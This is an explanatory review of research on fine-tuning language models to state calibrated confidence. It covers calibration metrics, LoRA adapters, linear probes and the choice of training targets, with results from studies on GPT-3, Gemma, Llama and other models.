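# Fine-tuning language models to report their own uncertainty: methods, adapters and what they change inside the network

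## What it means for a model to state calibrated confidence

A large language model can state its confidence in an answer as part of the text it generates. For example, when asked for 952 minus 55, a model can write "897" and then "Confidence: 61%". This example comes from *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), the first work to train a model to attach calibrated numbers of this kind to its answers. Such a number, or a word like "likely", is the model's verbal confidence (many papers say "verbalized confidence"). It is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so about 61% of the answers given with 61% confidence are correct. Readers can use calibrated numbers to decide which answers to check, and software can use them to pass doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model.

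Most models do not state calibrated confidence after ordinary training. Researchers can train a model further so that its stated confidence tends to match its accuracy much more closely. They often do this by adding a small set of new weights to the network and leaving the original weights unchanged. It is harder to determine whether the model is then reporting an uncertainty that it already represented internally.

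### Inside the network

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary based on the text so far, picks one and appends it. It produces a confidence such as "61%" the same way it produces an answer such as "897", by picking tokens that are probable at that point in the text.

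A typical model has several dozen layers. At each layer, the network holds a vector for every token position, called the hidden state, which often has several thousand entries. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes self-attention as the key innovation behind current models. Self-attention lets each position weight and gather information from other tokens, so the hidden state at the end of a question can carry information about the whole question. The network computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state.

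The numbers that define these operations are the weights, and training means adjusting them. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the weights until the network predicts a very large body of human text well. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the scores come from a second network fitted to people's choices between pairs of replies, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually combine several of these steps after pretraining to produce the instruction-tuned model that the public uses.

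Fine-tuning every weight of a large network is expensive. An adapter avoids this. In the common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a weight matrix W stays frozen and the network computes with

W′ = W + BA

instead. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. Training changes only A and B. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, that means 65,536 trainable numbers beside 16.8 million frozen ones, or 0.4%. The product BA has rank at most r, so the adapter can only read r directions of its input and write along r directions of its output. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, used adapters of rank 8 to train models to judge whether an answer is correct.

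A linear probe leaves the model as it is. The researcher runs the model on many questions, stores one hidden state h per question, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and p estimates the chance that the answer is right. The vector w picks out a direction in the space of hidden states, the correctness direction. When the probe works on new questions, the hidden states must contain information about correctness in a simple, readable form. It does not follow that the model makes any use of that information when it writes its answer or its confidence.

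### Where a confidence can come from

The most direct source is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. This works well on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and the probability of "B" can be compared with that of the other letters. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were well calibrated in this format, and that calibration improved with size. The method works poorly on open questions, because the probability then applies to a particular wording rather than to the claim it expresses. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice test that has one extra option, a synonym of another. A sensible model splits its probability between the two, so each looks uncertain even when the model is confident in the claim they share. Free text allows countless synonyms,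 and every additional word lowers the probability of the sequence further.

Sampling estimates confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and taking the share of answers that agree in meaning, however they are worded. Kapoor and colleagues drew ten answers per question and had a second model group them, which is slow because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. The method measures output consistency, or how concentrated the answers are, whether or not they are right. A model that has learned a popular misconception can give the same wrong answer all ten times.

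Kadavath and colleagues introduced two further quantities that much later work relies on. For P(True), they showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "True". For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained a small extra output on the network to predict, from the question alone, whether the model's sampled answers would be right. P(IK) was intended to describe the model itself, whereas P(True) describes a particular claim.

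Verbal confidence is the easiest measure to obtain, because the model simply writes a percentage or a word when asked. This works through any chat window, without access to probabilities or hidden states. Answers in words must first be converted to numbers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) did this with a survey in which 123 people said what probability they attached to phrases such as "almost certain". Unlike the other measures, verbal confidence is itself generated text, so it reflects the writing habits the model learned in training.

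The remaining source of a confidence estimate is a probe on the hidden states. It requires a set of graded answers and access to the network's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

### Calibration and discrimination

Formally, a model is calibrated if, for every value p, the answers it gives with stated confidence p have probability p of being right. Discrimination is a separate property, which is how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers the model uses.

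Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and 0 is best. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

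Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A states 60% confidence in every answer. Model B states 95% confidence in its six right answers and 85% in its four wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six right answers | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence on the four wrong answers | 60% | 85% |
| ECE (ten equal bins) | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
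| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.29 |

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B's answers fall into two bins. The upper bin holds 60% of the answers and has a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy. The lower bin holds the other 40% and has a gap of 0.85, so Model B's ECE is (0.6 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0.85) = 0.37. But its AUROC is 1, because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

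Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A user who has noticed the pattern in Model B's confidence can find all four errors, even though the model is badly calibrated. Model B is also easier to repair, since a lookup table that turns 95% into 100% and 85% into 0% makes it perfect. No relabelling can help Model A, because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a paper reports only a lower ECE after training, its model may therefore have become more like Model A. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a coin-flipper that always states 50%, which has a perfect ECE on yes/no questions.

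A second weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the answers are binned. With five bins instead of ten, all of Model B's answers fall into one bin with an average confidence of 0.91, and its ECE drops to 0.31 though the model is unchanged. Papers use different numbers of bins, and some, including that of Kadavath and colleagues, put an equal number of answers in each bin. It is therefore safer to compare ECE values within one paper than between papers.

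Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found something close to Model B in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list a hundred open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, with a probability for each. They removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, which left 87. The average stated chance was 0.617, but the model solved only nine, or 0.103. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that comes from stating 50% every time. But the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a stated chance of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The stated chances were therefore quite good as a guide to where to use computing time, even though they were close to worthless as probabilities. The AUROC in particular is a rough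 figure, because there were only nine successes and the design excluded any problem with a stated chance below 50%.

### Models without training on confidence

Language models are usually overconfident when researchers simply ask them to state their confidence as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of eleven models released in 2024 and 2025, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. These averages conceal larger errors that partly cancel. In one task, a model guesses the age at which a person of a given sex and current age will die, then states the chance that the guess is within a certain number of years of the truth. The real chance comes from official life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%. For twenty years, they stated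 80.5%, while the real chance was 92.0%. Their stated confidence rose with the real chance but not by enough, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people since the 1970s.

In smaller models, stated confidence may hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. They answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probability they gave to their answers. So a model could spread its probability over several options on a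 question and still write a number near 100.

Calibration depends heavily on the kind of question. Across the twelve models in *BAS* (2026), ECE ranged from 49% to 84% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with free-form answers. On multiple-choice medical questions, the large models had an ECE close to zero. Calibration also depends on how the model is asked to state its confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model was tested in situations where it should have been uncertain. It claimed certainty in 14% of them when it had to answer in words and in 80% when it had to pick a number from a scale.

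More capable models do better on average, though not reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence earns a Brier score of 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and five of the fifteen did worse than random guessing at 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence levels and was, if anything, underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which came last with 0.367, put nearly all its answers either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on a chart-reading quiz, with only 102 scored answers per model. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same high confidence on average, 97.9% and 97.8%, but were right 97.1% and 84.3% of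 the time, respectively.

Calibration error can fall over time simply because models answer more questions correctly, even if they remain just as confident. The leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of very hard expert questions, shows each model's accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error. The first models tested had errors above 80 points and accuracies below 10%. The current leader is right on 54.8% of questions with an error of 39, but a model with the same accuracy would also have an error of 39 if it stated 94% confidence in every answer. Higher accuracy alone can't explain the runner-up's error of 20 at 46.5% accuracy, because an error that low means its average confidence is at most about 67%.

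### Why ordinary training inflates the numbers

Pretraining rewards calibrated token probabilities. If a certain token follows a passage 60% of the time in the training text, the model minimises its loss by giving that token a probability of 0.6. This is the usual explanation for why base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Pretraining does not reward calibration in the same way when a model writes its confidence as a percentage. When "I'm 90% sure" appears in the training text, the loss depends on how well the model predicts those tokens, not on whether the model's own answers are right. The model therefore learns "how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do" (*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, 2026).

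People are a poor source of confidence levels for a model to imitate. Many are badly calibrated, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, and a model that imitated human writers perfectly would reproduce that fault. Even a well-calibrated writer's confidence reflects the writer's chance of being right, not the model's. Lin and colleagues observed that GPT-3 beat most humans on a computer security quiz but was far worse than them at multiplying three small numbers, so human confidence would be too low for the model on the quiz and too high on the multiplication. Models' stated confidences show traces of this imitation. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the confidences that ordinary chat models gave on the lifespan task were multiples of five, which people also favor. For models that reason at length before answering, the figure was 61.1%.

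Preference training adds to the problem. Tian and colleagues explain the effect on token probabilities by saying that RLHF encourages a model to concentrate probability on the answer people like best, whereas pretraining encouraged it to match how often each answer occurs. The mechanism for written confidence is simpler, since people tend to prefer replies that sound sure. Zhou and colleagues, as reported in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), suspect that this preference is one reason why models are less accurate when they use words of certainty. The other reason they propose is pretraining text from online forums, where questions sound highly confident and answers are often hedged. Leng and colleagues found the same bias in reward models, which often score high-confidence replies better whether or not they are correct, according to *Large Language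 Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) likewise suggests that post-training strengthens a default towards stating high numbers, but it could not test this because it examined only instruction-tuned models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test. On average, the ECE of the answer probabilities rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.19 after instruction tuning, and to 0.22 with the usual chat formatting, while accuracy improved by a few points. For written percentages, they had the models rate all four options of each question in turn, three of which are always wrong. The average ECE of these percentages was 0.39 in the base models and 0.61 in the instruction-tuned models with chat formatting. These results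 support both explanations. The written percentages were already poorly calibrated before preference training, as imitation would predict, and became considerably worse afterwards. The base figure may be unreliable, though, because a base model is not built to answer questions about its own certainty and may handle the request badly.

In a further experiment, they presented the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had typed, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The stated percentage was on average 18 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. The question and answer were identical, so the extra confidence came from who appeared to have given the answer.

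Tian and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2023. They found that after RLHF, a model's written confidence was often better calibrated than the probability it assigned to its answer. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.024 for written confidence and 0.078 for answer probability. However, GPT-4 answered most of the trivia questions correctly, and high stated confidence adds little calibration error when most answers are right. On TruthfulQA, a question set built around common misconceptions, the ECE of its written confidence was 0.350.

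### What a better number would mean

If ordinary training doesn't tie the written number to how often the model is right, an obvious remedy is to add training that does. The hidden states seem to contain more information than the written number conveys. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the written confidence was close to chance. Training might connect the number to that internal signal and so produce a faithful report, a stated confidence that depends on the model's internal uncertainty. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from ordinary calibration, since a stated number can match the model's accuracy without matching its internal uncertainty.

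A model can also reach a low ECE without using anything that happened while it worked out the answer. Suppose it has learned to write 90% beside additions and 20% beside long multiplications, and those are its true success rates. It is well calibrated, and its confidence even discriminates between right and wrong answers, but that confidence depends only on the type of sum. Kadavath and colleagues worried that their own P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model can answer it. Lin and colleagues noted that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, though they thought this unlikely for theirs. ECE and AUROC scores look much the same in all these cases, so they leave open whether training teaches a model to say what it already registers internally or teaches something else that earns the same score.

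## What the stated confidence is trained to match

To train a model to state its confidence, researchers need examples that pair a question and an answer with the number the model should write. An answer key shows whether the answer is right but not what confidence to state, so researchers need a rule for choosing the number, and that rule determines which quantity the model learns to report. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes supervised methods in general as deriving the number from whether the model's own answers were correct. But some methods use other sources, and those that rely on correctness use it in different ways.

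### Four targets and a hard case

The simplest target is observed correctness, with a label of 100% for a right answer and 0% for a wrong one. These extreme labels can still teach calibration because a model usually can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. If 70% of the answers it can't tell apart are right, a suitable loss is lowest when the model states 70% for all of them.

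Another target is the model's accuracy over several attempts, either repeated answers to one question or answers to different questions of the same type. This target is already a probability, and it is the same for every answer in the group.

Researchers can also derive the target from the model's own behaviour, without an answer key. The target can be output consistency, here the share of sampled answers that agree with the one given, or the probability the model assigned to the answer's tokens.

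The remaining option is to use a probe's estimate, read from the hidden states, as the number to write.

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question ten times, picking the same wrong option nine times and the right one once. The table shows the confidence it would learn to state under each target, and its Brier score over the ten answers if it learned the target perfectly.

| Target | Beside the wrong answer | Beside the right answer | Brier score |
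|---|---|---|---|
| Observed correctness | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Accuracy on this question | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Accuracy on similar questions, if that is 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.34 |
| Output consistency | 90% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Token probability | about 90% | about 10% | about 0.81 |
| Probe output | depends on the hidden states | depends on the hidden states | unknown |

With observed correctness as the target, the model can score perfectly only if it can tell its right answer from its wrong one. Otherwise, its stated confidence will drift towards 10% for both, which is its accuracy on this question. Accuracy on similar questions doesn't reflect how misleading this one is. Output consistency teaches the model to be 90% sure of a mistake. That number accurately measures how settled the model is on its answer, but it is useless to a reader who wants to know whether the answer is right. A probe might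 work, but it would have to find a difference between the hidden states behind a firm misconception and those behind a known fact, and the model would learn any mistakes the probe made.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error when fifteen further samples all agree with it. Reasoning at length before answering seems to make such agreement more likely. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Training stated confidence to match output consistency is therefore riskier for reasoning models than for the models on which researchers first tried it.

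### GPT-3 and CalibratedMath

Lin and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, to state confidence that matched its accuracy on similar questions. They tested it on CalibratedMath, a suite they wrote with 21 kinds of arithmetic task and a program that generates the questions. Each task has sub-tasks that differ in number of digits and number format, and GPT-3 was far less accurate on some sub-tasks than on others.

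Lin and colleagues sampled 100 questions from every sub-task in the training set, recorded GPT-3's answers and used the share that were right as the confidence label for all 100. For example, GPT-3 correctly answered that 7 less than 58 is 51, but the label was 44% because the model got only 44% of such questions right. They acknowledge that this rule can produce poor labels. The answer 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

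The rule gave about 10,000 examples. In each one, the model saw a question with GPT-3's answer and learned to write only the confidence, so the answers stayed fixed. The coarse labels caused a problem late in training. If GPT-3 gets one of two questions in a sub-task right, both are labeled 50%, and a model that correctly wrote 100% and 0% would count as wrong on both. Lin and colleagues therefore stopped training after about 2,700 examples, when the match to the labels was still improving but the Brier score on individual training answers was not.

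The test questions differed from the training questions in content and difficulty. Training used addition, subtraction and similar tasks with one right answer, on which GPT-3's median accuracy was 21%. One test set, Multi-answer, had questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy on this set was 65%, so a model that had only learned to state low confidence would do badly. The other test set, Multiply-divide, was somewhat harder than the training set.

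Lin and colleagues compared the trained verbal confidence with three alternatives. The first was the probability that GPT-3 without fine-tuning assigned to its answer. The second was the probability of the word "True" after the answer, from a GPT-3 trained on whether each individual answer was right. The third was the constant confidence that scored best on the training set. The calibration error in the table is close to ECE, but each bin holds the same number of answers.

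| | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, trained | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

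Verbal confidence was clearly best on Multi-answer. On Multiply-divide, it only matched the constant baseline on the Brier score and had the worst calibration error of the four methods. Multi-answer also puts the answer's probability at a disadvantage, because GPT-3 could be sure to name a prime and still spread its probability over dozens of primes.

The first two rows of the table come close to a comparison of targets, since one model was trained on the accuracy of each sub-task and the other on the correctness of each answer. Neither target gave better results on both test sets. The model trained on individual answers probably overfitted, as Lin and colleagues note, because they had no comparable signal for stopping its training early.

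The advantage also depended on the training questions. When Lin and colleagues trained on Multiply-divide instead, the Brier score on Multi-answer was 0.363, only slightly better than the 0.374 from the answer's probability. GPT-3 did so badly on Multiply-divide that few training labels were above 50%. The trained model seemed to write only numbers that had appeared as labels, so it had few high ones to use.

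Lin and colleagues then tested whether the model had simply learned to write down its token probabilities. If it had, the two measures would do well and badly on the same questions. On Multi-answer, the written confidence did much better than the answer's probability. On Multiply-divide, the two measures' Brier scores across sub-tasks were only modestly correlated. This is good evidence against copying, but it doesn't identify what the model used instead.

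GPT-3 may have based its stated confidence on surface cues, such as the size of the numbers. To test this, a logistic regression was fitted to the same labels using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It was compared with a version of GPT-3 that expressed confidence using five arbitrary names, such as "john" and "sam", instead of percentages. (The names worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest".) On Multiply-divide, the regression had a Brier score of 0.177 and GPT-3 had 0.127 (lower is better). On Multi-answer, the scores were almost equal, at 0.297 and 0.290, though the regression's calibration error was higher. Surface cues therefore explain part of the result, and perhaps a large part on Multi-answer.

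Lin and colleagues favoured another explanation, that training had taught GPT-3 to use features it already had. A linear probe on embeddings from a related GPT-3 model predicted correctness on Multiply-divide with a Brier score of 0.140, nearly as good as the trained confidence. When GPT-3 was given 50 examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned, its confidence was almost as well calibrated. Fifty examples cover only a small part of the tasks and difficulty levels, so GPT-3 probably did not learn new features from them. Lin and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

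### Accuracy on the question itself

More recent methods usually compute a separate target for each question. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and called the method confidence-supervised fine-tuning. The model writes ten solutions to each problem, and the target is the share that reach the right answer:

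target = (number of right answers) / 10

In training, the model sees the problem, a solution and a request to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The loss covers only the confidence tokens, not the reasoning or the answer. Jang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters this way on about 750 problems.

For Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, AUROC on new GSM8K problems rose from 0.51 to 0.81 and ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057. For the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68 and ECE fell from 0.193 to 0.055. When the Llama model was trained on random labels as a control, its ECE was about 0.11, so roughly two thirds of the improvement in ECE didn't require labels that matched the problems. Random labels can teach an overconfident model to state lower confidence on average, which is enough to reduce ECE, but they can't teach it which answers to doubt. The rise in AUROC is therefore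 the more informative result.

The training also changed how the model solved problems. About 20% of its solutions now contained checks such as "let me double-check", compared with under 1.5% before. The checks were most frequent when confidence was low, and solutions with a stated confidence of 0 were nearly five times as long as the untrained model's. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3% on GSM8K, and from 41.2% to 56.6% on MATH-500, which has harder problems that the model had not trained on. With random labels, most of the extra length and most of the gain on GSM8K disappeared, so both depended on labels that carried information about the problem.

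No training example showed the model how to check its work. This behavior probably arose through the adapter, which is active both when the model writes its solution and when it rates it. A change that helps the model predict a low number can therefore alter the solution too. Hard problems could produce both long solutions and low confidence without either causing the other, so finding the two together does not establish that the model checks its work because it detects its own uncertainty.

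Jang and colleagues also had the trained model state its confidence before it began to reason, and the calibration curve was much the same. This is unsurprising because all ten solutions to a problem share one target number, so training does little to make the model distinguish a good solution from a bad one. The model learns something closer to P(IK), the chance that it can answer the question, than to P(True), the chance that this answer is right.

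### A failed experiment on Gemma 3 4B

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* used almost the same target on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Its author, Jon-Paul Cacioli, preregistered the plan, fixing the method and the criteria for success in advance. Gemma answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers to each question set its target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan also included a filter that limited training to questions on which Gemma's most frequent answer was right, so that the model would not learn to give wrong answers.

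The filter removed 893 questions and kept 1,107. Gemma had answered nearly all of the kept questions correctly ten times out of ten, so the target was almost always 95%. A model can match such targets by writing 95% every time, and Gemma nearly did so. AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the preregistered rule was to stop.

Cacioli then restored the 893 questions and changed nothing else. AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 available from the entropy of the model's first answer token, a measure of how widely the model spread its probability across possible tokens. Restoring the questions was not in the plan, so the result needs replication.

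In a control experiment, Cacioli trained Gemma on the same questions and answers but shuffled the confidence targets among them. The mix of high and low numbers was unchanged and the model fitted its training data equally well, but its AUROC on new questions was 0.501, about chance. Training on low numbers was therefore not enough without the correct pairing of numbers and questions. The model trained on the unshuffled targets had learned which questions the low numbers belonged to, and this carried over to new questions.

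Even the successful model almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%. It learned this from its targets, which were mostly extreme because Gemma had got 85% of the training questions either always right or always wrong. The model was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% confidence and 77.1% of those it gave 95%, so its confidence was useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, but its calibration was mediocre, with an ECE of about 0.18.

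The filter didn't prevent a loss of accuracy either. Trivia accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6% with the filter and to 49.7% without it, so wrong answers in the training data probably didn't cause the drop. Unlike Jang and colleagues, Cacioli trained the model on the answer as well as the confidence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% after training with the real targets, but the gain is hard to interpret because the answer format also changed and the control model gave a readable answer to only 66 of the 498 questions.

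Both papers compute their targets by counting right answers, which requires an answer key, although they call the targets self-consistency. In the hard case, their targets would be 10% and 15%, whereas the model's agreement with itself is 90%. The name also makes one of Cacioli's results look more practical than it is. The ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999, and the paper presents the trained confidence as a compressed version of it that takes less compute. But a system in use can't compute that signal because it has no answer key. The 0.999 mainly shows that ten graded attempts at a question predict the result of another attempt.

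### Output consistency and the answer key

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, started from output consistency in the strict sense. They sampled ten answers per question, kept the most common one and recorded its share s. They then looked up a(s), the accuracy of the most common answer across all questions with the same share, and trained the model to write

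target = a(s) + ε

where ε is a small random number between −0.05 and 0.05. On a hard multiple-choice test, for instance, agreement in eight samples out of ten might go with an accuracy of only 35%, so the model would learn to write about 35%. This is accuracy on similar questions again, but here "similar" means that the model agreed with itself equally often.

To see what the lookup contributed, they also trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write s itself. The table shows its scores before training and after each kind of training.

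| Test set | AUROC: before | AUROC: s as target | AUROC: a(s) as target | ECE: before | ECE: s as target | ECE: a(s) as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Overall, the lookup cut ECE by 0.27 but did not measurably change discrimination (AUROC differed by 0.01, within the margin of error). The gains in discrimination and calibration therefore have separate sources. The model learned which answers to doubt from the agreement among its own answers, which takes no answer key. Learning how low its stated confidence should be did require the key, but only to compute the average accuracy at each level of agreement.

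The ECE values before training overstate how poorly calibrated the model is on ordinary questions. Steyvers and colleagues had filtered both the training and test sets to remove many of the questions on which all ten samples agreed, and this lowered the model's accuracy. The random term ε made no measurable difference to either score, but on TriviaQA the model used 81 different confidence values with it and only 12 without it. Accuracy hardly changed although the training covered the answers too, so training on answers doesn't always cause a loss like Gemma's. Learning to state its confidence didn't make the model better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

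### Token probability as the target

In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) trained models to match their stated confidence to the probability they gave their chosen answer, without using an answer key. They asked multiple-choice questions, recorded the probability of the chosen letter, and copied each reply, replacing the stated confidence with this probability. They then trained LoRA adapters with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply in a pair more likely relative to the other. The preferred reply was always the edited copy.

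The method reduced the average gap between stated confidence and token probability in only one of three models. The gap fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, but grew from 23.0 to 48.9 for Mistral 7B and from 38.7 to 44.0 for Llama 3.2 3B. Zhang and colleagues point out that Gemma's stated confidences and token probabilities already lay mostly between 90% and 100%, so the training may only have strengthened its tendency to state high numbers.

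In the two failures, the adapter changed the token probabilities that Zhang and colleagues had measured before training and used as the target. After training, Mistral stated 40% to 50% confidence for most questions, while its token probabilities had risen and were more often between 75% and 100%. Accuracy also changed, falling from 32.8% to 21.0% for Mistral on TruthfulQA and rising from 47.1% to 64.0% for Llama on a science quiz. Unlike an answer key, a model's own probabilities change during training, so any method that uses them as a target has to measure them again or keep them from drifting.

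Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model's stated confidence match its token probabilities, but did not test the stated confidence against accuracy. Success would not have guaranteed calibration, because instruction tuning makes token probabilities overconfident, and a model that reported them perfectly would state overconfident numbers too.

### Combining accuracy and agreement

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, argue that accuracy over samples leaves out something important. A model that gives ten different wrong answers is guessing, whereas one that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a firm false belief, and both have an accuracy of zero. Their method, CogAlign, uses a target that depends on how the wrong answers are spread:

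target = s + 0.25 · (1 − s) · H, if s is above 0

target = 0.25 · (1 − u) · (1 − H), if s is 0

s is the share of right answers and u is the share of replies such as "I don't know". H is the entropy of the wrong answers, which is 0 when they are all the same and approaches 1 when all ten differ. In the first formula, "I don't know" also counts as a wrong answer in H.

In the hard case, s is 0.1 and H is 0, so the target is 10%. If the nine wrong answers were all different, it would be 31%. The increase makes sense because models often give their most probable answer instead of a random sample, and the right answer is more likely to be the most probable one when no single wrong answer is common. The second formula is harder to justify as a guide to correctness. If the tenth answer were the same wrong one as the other nine, the target would rise from 10% to 25%, although the model would now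 be wrong every time. Li and colleagues intend this, because they want the number to reflect how firmly the model believes its answer. But it would mislead a reader who takes it as the chance of being right, and 25% is also a strange number for an answer the model gave all ten times.

Li and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for stating numbers close to a target. In their main tests, a mixed target that combined sampling accuracy and entropy did better than either alone. On questions like those in training, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.265 to 0.075 with the mixed target, compared with 0.102 for accuracy alone and 0.115 for entropy alone. For Mistral 7B, the ECE was 0.078 with the mixed target, 0.148 with accuracy and 0.154 with entropy. Results on unfamiliar question sets were less uniform. On science questions, Llama's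 ECE was 0.063 with the mixed target and 0.060 with accuracy alone.

### Targets from a probe

A probe's output has an advantage over a right-or-wrong label as a training target, because it is already a probability and varies from answer to answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested this kind of target without retraining the language model. Kale first trained a probe on graded answers, using hidden states from after the model had answered. A second predictor then learned to reproduce the first probe's estimates using only hidden states from before the answer, by minimising the squared difference. For comparison, Kale trained another probe on the same pre-answer hidden states with right-or-wrong labels.

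Averaged over five open models, the AUROC on factual questions was 0.696 for the early probe with ordinary labels, 0.731 for the predictor with probe targets and 0.756 for the late probe. On mathematics, the figures were 0.634, 0.652 and 0.668. The early probe and the predictor used the same early hidden states, so the predictor's gain came from better targets. A single right-or-wrong label is a noisy sign of how likely an answer was to be right, and the late probe smooths out some of that noise.

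Kale also reports that training on 25 examples with probe targets works better than training on 25 with ordinary labels. This comparison favours the probe targets, because the late probe that produced them was trained on roughly a thousand graded answers. The method therefore saves labels only where such a probe already exists.

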